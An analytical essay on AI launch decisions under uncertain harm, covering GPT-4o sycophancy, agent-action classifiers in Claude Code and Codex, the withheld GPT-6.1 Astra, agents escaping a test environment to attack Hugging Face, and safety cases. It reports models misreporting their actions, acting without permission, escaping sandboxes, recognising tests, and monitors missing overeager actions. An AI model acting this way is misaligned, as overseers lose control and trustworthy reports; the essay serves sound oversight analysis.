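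Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat propose a graded standard, in which the threshold varies with the disease. Bates and colleagues point out that this proposal takes the supply of drugs as given, but a looser threshold would attract more companies with drugs they expect to fail. A product team could respond similarly by describing a serious harm as mild to get the easier test. Someone outside the team should therefore classify the harm before the test starts.

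## What have AI developers done when tests left harm uncertain?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to launch it.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Offline evaluations scored its answers to stored sets of questions. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small A/B test recorded users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and their usage patterns. The evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the experienced staff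 felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these misgivings, then launched it because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy, so there was no "not significant" harm result to misread as evidence of safety. OpenAI doesn't report the A/B test's size, power or confidence intervals, but a larger test of the same kind would only have shown more precisely how much users liked the new version.

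The A/B test's success metric was also part of the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the A/B test. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to get them in the test too, whether or not its advice is good.

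Counting injuries in an A/B test would have been difficult. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one of ChatGPT praising someone who had stopped taking medication, and cites an estimate of 500 million weekly users. If the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, that would be 5,000 people, but a test with 50,000 people on the new version would have a 61% chance of including none of them.

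The behaviour that leads to such injuries is much easier to measure. If the share of sycophantic answers had doubled from 10% to 20%, a test with 500 stored prompts for each version would almost certainly have detected it. Georgetown Law points to public datasets for measuring sycophancy.

### How much is a tester's unease worth?

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and that the scores looked strong apart from the testers' impressions. He adds that models often feel odd during development, and that it can be hard to say what is wrong with them.

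How much weight the testers' unease deserves depends on how often they are also uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose they are uneasy about 80% of bad updates. If they are also uneasy about half of the good ones, unease is only 1.6 times as likely with a bad update as with a good one. If they are uneasy about one good update in twenty, it is 16 times as likely. OpenAI's account gives no record of how testers' past unease compared with outcomes, although the company could build one by asking testers for a written verdict before each launch.

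OpenAI had been using its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". But the promise does not specify how uneasy testers must be to block a launch. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking what performance threshold OpenAI required for deployment, and noted that the company had not arranged independent verification of its fixes.

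### Coding agents that ask less often

Developers of coding agents have made the same kind of change as the invented company in the running example. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying attention to what they approve. Some users turned the prompts off. In March 2026, Anthropic offered auto mode as an alternative. In this mode, a classifier (a separate AI check) examines actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous.

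gu-log (2026) and BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* relay the results of Anthropic's tests. An "overeager" action is one in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. The intervals in the last column follow from the percentages and the numbers of cases.

| Error | Cases tested | Error rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action | 10,000 real actions | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
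| Missing an overeager action | 52 real actions | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Missing a leak of private data | 1,000 synthetic cases | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, that its classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions. But it had almost 200 times as many cases for measuring false alarms as for measuring these misses. The true miss rate could be as low as one in eleven or as high as nearly one in three.

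The table also can't show whether auto mode is safer than asking the user. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions. Users approve nearly all the prompts they see, but most of those prompts are presumably for harmless actions. Auto mode would be a large improvement if users would have approved nearly all of the 52 as well, but it would be worse if they would have caught nine in ten and let through about five. To find out, someone would have to show the same actions to people in the middle of ordinary work.

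Comparing auto mode with permission prompts matters more now than when auto mode first came out. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks. That claim needs little evidence, because a filter that misses one dangerous action in six still stops the other five. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on four of its plans, so the filter now also replaces permission prompts for people who would otherwise have kept them.

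The classifier has a fast first stage that blocks anything suspicious and a slower second stage that rechecks what the first flagged. The second stage cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raises the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If ten in every 10,000 actions are overeager, the second stage avoids about 800 needless blocks for each extra overeager action it lets through. If only one in 10,000 is overeager, it avoids about 8,000. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage an overeager action does and how much a needless block disrupts work. The disruption may be small, since Anthropic says that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block or asks the user.

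OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited permissions, and used to ask the user before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review, a second AI agent decides whether to allow those actions. OpenAI reports that Codex now stops for human approval about 200 times less often.

When OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, it approved 99.1% of them. The company correctly treats this as evidence of usability rather than safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. To measure safety, it used synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) relays the company's results, in which the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions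 in text the agent reads.

OpenAI made the modest claim that the tests gave it "enough confidence to deploy it internally". Even so, synthetic cases can test only for dangers that someone has thought of, and they don't show how often those dangers arise in real use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the system is not a guarantee and that it examines only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI puts the approval rate across all actions at 99.93%, which implies that only about 8% of actions reach the reviewer. An agent that is allowed to edit a project folder could probably delete the user's work there without any review. The tests would not count this as a miss, although it is the harm that the invented company worries about.

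### The release OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in telling users which actions it had taken. Jain said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

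OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat certain behaviours, including deception, as reasons to block a launch. This time the company had tests for deception, and they showed a worsening. An ordinary inferiority test would also have been enough to block the launch, so we can't infer from this case what OpenAI would do with a model whose deception tests were too small to rule out a worsening.

OpenAI also gave up relatively little by withholding the model. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a recent model, and OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal part of business. Zvi considers it good news on balance, though he expects the same problems to recur.

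### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

For the most severe harms, developers have gone further and acted before they had evidence that a model was dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against its use in making weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Under this approach, as under the non-inferiority rule, an inconclusive result leads to more protection.

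OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then applied its strictest security controls to Astra, extended monitoring to all uses of the model that involved tools, and left many Astra workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold to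 "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", partly because its agents had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI reported that these measures caused significant costs and delays to its research, and monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. But the company could still develop Astra and release it in September. Adding safeguards costs less than withholding a model, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of danger. If the safeguards cost S and would prevent a loss L from a dangerous model, they are worth having whenever the probability of danger exceeds S / L. When the loss is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2%.

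OpenAI applies the same convention to individual alarms. When an activity triggers an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI did not apply this rule to the GPT-4o launch, which went ahead while the testers still had unresolved doubts.

However, under the framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. Most of these criteria are sensible for choosing where to be strict, but "measurable" is less so because it limits the reversed burden of proof to dangers for which someone can build a test. Sycophancy caused harm in April 2025, when nobody was measuring it for launch decisions.

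### What would rule a danger out?

If a developer gives a model 50 independent attempts at a serious cyberattack in a simulation and all 50 fail, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 6%. At that rate, an attacker who used the model for 20 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out the danger, the developer therefore has to state the highest success rate it would accept, as in a non-inferiority test, and that limit has to account for how often people will try.

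A failed attempt is also reassuring only if it shows that the model couldn't do the task. The model may instead have lacked the right tools or instructions, or behaved differently because it recognised the test. *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Russian-language news report from РБК-Украина in December 2026, summarises OpenAI's discussion of this problem. Fixed tests allow comparisons between models but cover only known risks, and models can learn to recognise them. Teams of AI agents can search for new faults, but what they find depends on their access and resources and doesn't show how often a fault occurs in real use. Observation after launch adds realistic evidence, but by then users are already exposed. OpenAI argues, correctly, that the three methods together are more convincing than any one of them, but developers who combine them still need to set a limit on how much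 danger is acceptable.

The largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology shows how hard the evidence is to supply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work like that needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was completion of three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

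Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 completed all three (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A higher success rate means more danger in this trial, so the non-significant result (p = 0.759) looks reassuring.

The non-significant result from Hong and colleagues is weak evidence of safety. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result was therefore about 1.5 times as likely if LLMs had no effect as if they doubled the odds. The actual counts are slightly more reassuring, favouring no effect over a doubling by about 2.4 to 1.

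Other outcomes suggest that LLMs did help. Of the people with LLMs, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The LLM group also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that posterior is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that LLMs more than double the success rate is about 13%.

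| Claim about LLMs from mid-2025 | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| They gave novices no help. | No. The intervals include large benefits, and most intermediate results favour LLMs. |
| They did not add 15 percentage points to the completion rate, the increase that forecasters expected. | Yes. The interval for the difference ends at about +7 points. |
| They did not double the completion rate. | No. The interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. |
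| They helped with some steps. | Probably. The model gives an 81% to 96% probability of better progress, depending on the task. |

The second and third rows differ because the completion rate was low. Doubling 6.6% adds only 6.6 percentage points, so the trial can rule out a large absolute increase but not a large relative one. With the same base rate, a trial would need about 365 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if LLMs had no effect. That is almost five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

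The researchers say that access to LLMs "did not improve completion" of the main outcome, which goes further than the data allow, but they add that the low success rates limit what the trial can show. They also say their pooled estimate excludes effects above 2.6-fold, but that limit applies to the average across tasks and depends on a statistical model they chose afterwards. They note that experts don't agree on how much help to novices would be meaningful. Without that agreement, there is no margin to test against, so no trial of any size can show that the help is acceptably small.

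The trial also doesn't show that later models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models, because both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that LLMs raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work may need manual skills that text can't convey, or Hong's trial may have been too small to show the benefit. The two results don't contradict each other, and a developer would be wrong to use only the one that suited its plans.

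### Safety cases before training

If no single test can rule out a danger, a developer can try to combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for advanced AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, Anthropic had promised an "affirmative case" about the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals.

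On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training as well as release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is not ready for the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

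The proposed documents cover three kinds of protection: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment in sandboxes, and live monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes the review process. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the people who want to train the model must answer. Senior reviewers then decide, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

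Under these rules, a team that lacks convincing evidence can't train the model. The written dissent would also have given the uneasy GPT-4o testers a formal way to object. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly covers deployment by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

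A safety case depends on its premises, and some of OpenAI's have failed. By mid-August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company had tightened network restrictions, strengthened isolation and introduced continuous security testing. A team could have cited these measures to argue that its models were contained. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

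OpenAI uses several layers of protection, so that others still work if one fails. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose the model's training, the sandbox and the monitor each fail to stop a dangerous action one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one such action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they share a cause, the figure could be close to one in ten. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested might behave well in the evaluations and also avoid whatever the monitor looks for. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block a run.

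Zvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them in full, but doubts that they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about their reliance on lists of risks, since a list would not have helped with GPT-4o unless someone had thought to include sycophancy. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would produce much more data, because attempts are more common than disasters, just as sycophantic answers are more common than the injuries they cause.

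OpenAI wants other developers to accept a similar burden of proof. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November the company called on developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. It proposed basing the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued for common standards partly because its own September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company that demands strong evidence from itself can lose customers to one that doesn't, much as a careful team inside a company can lose out to one that runs small tests.

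A non-inferiority test has a fixed error rate, but nobody knows how often senior reviewers would accept a convincing safety case for a dangerous training run. A track record would reduce that uncertainty only slowly. After 20 approved runs without a serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate would still be about 14% per run. That calculation also assumes the runs are alike, while OpenAI expects each new level of capability to bring complexity that earlier levels did not have.
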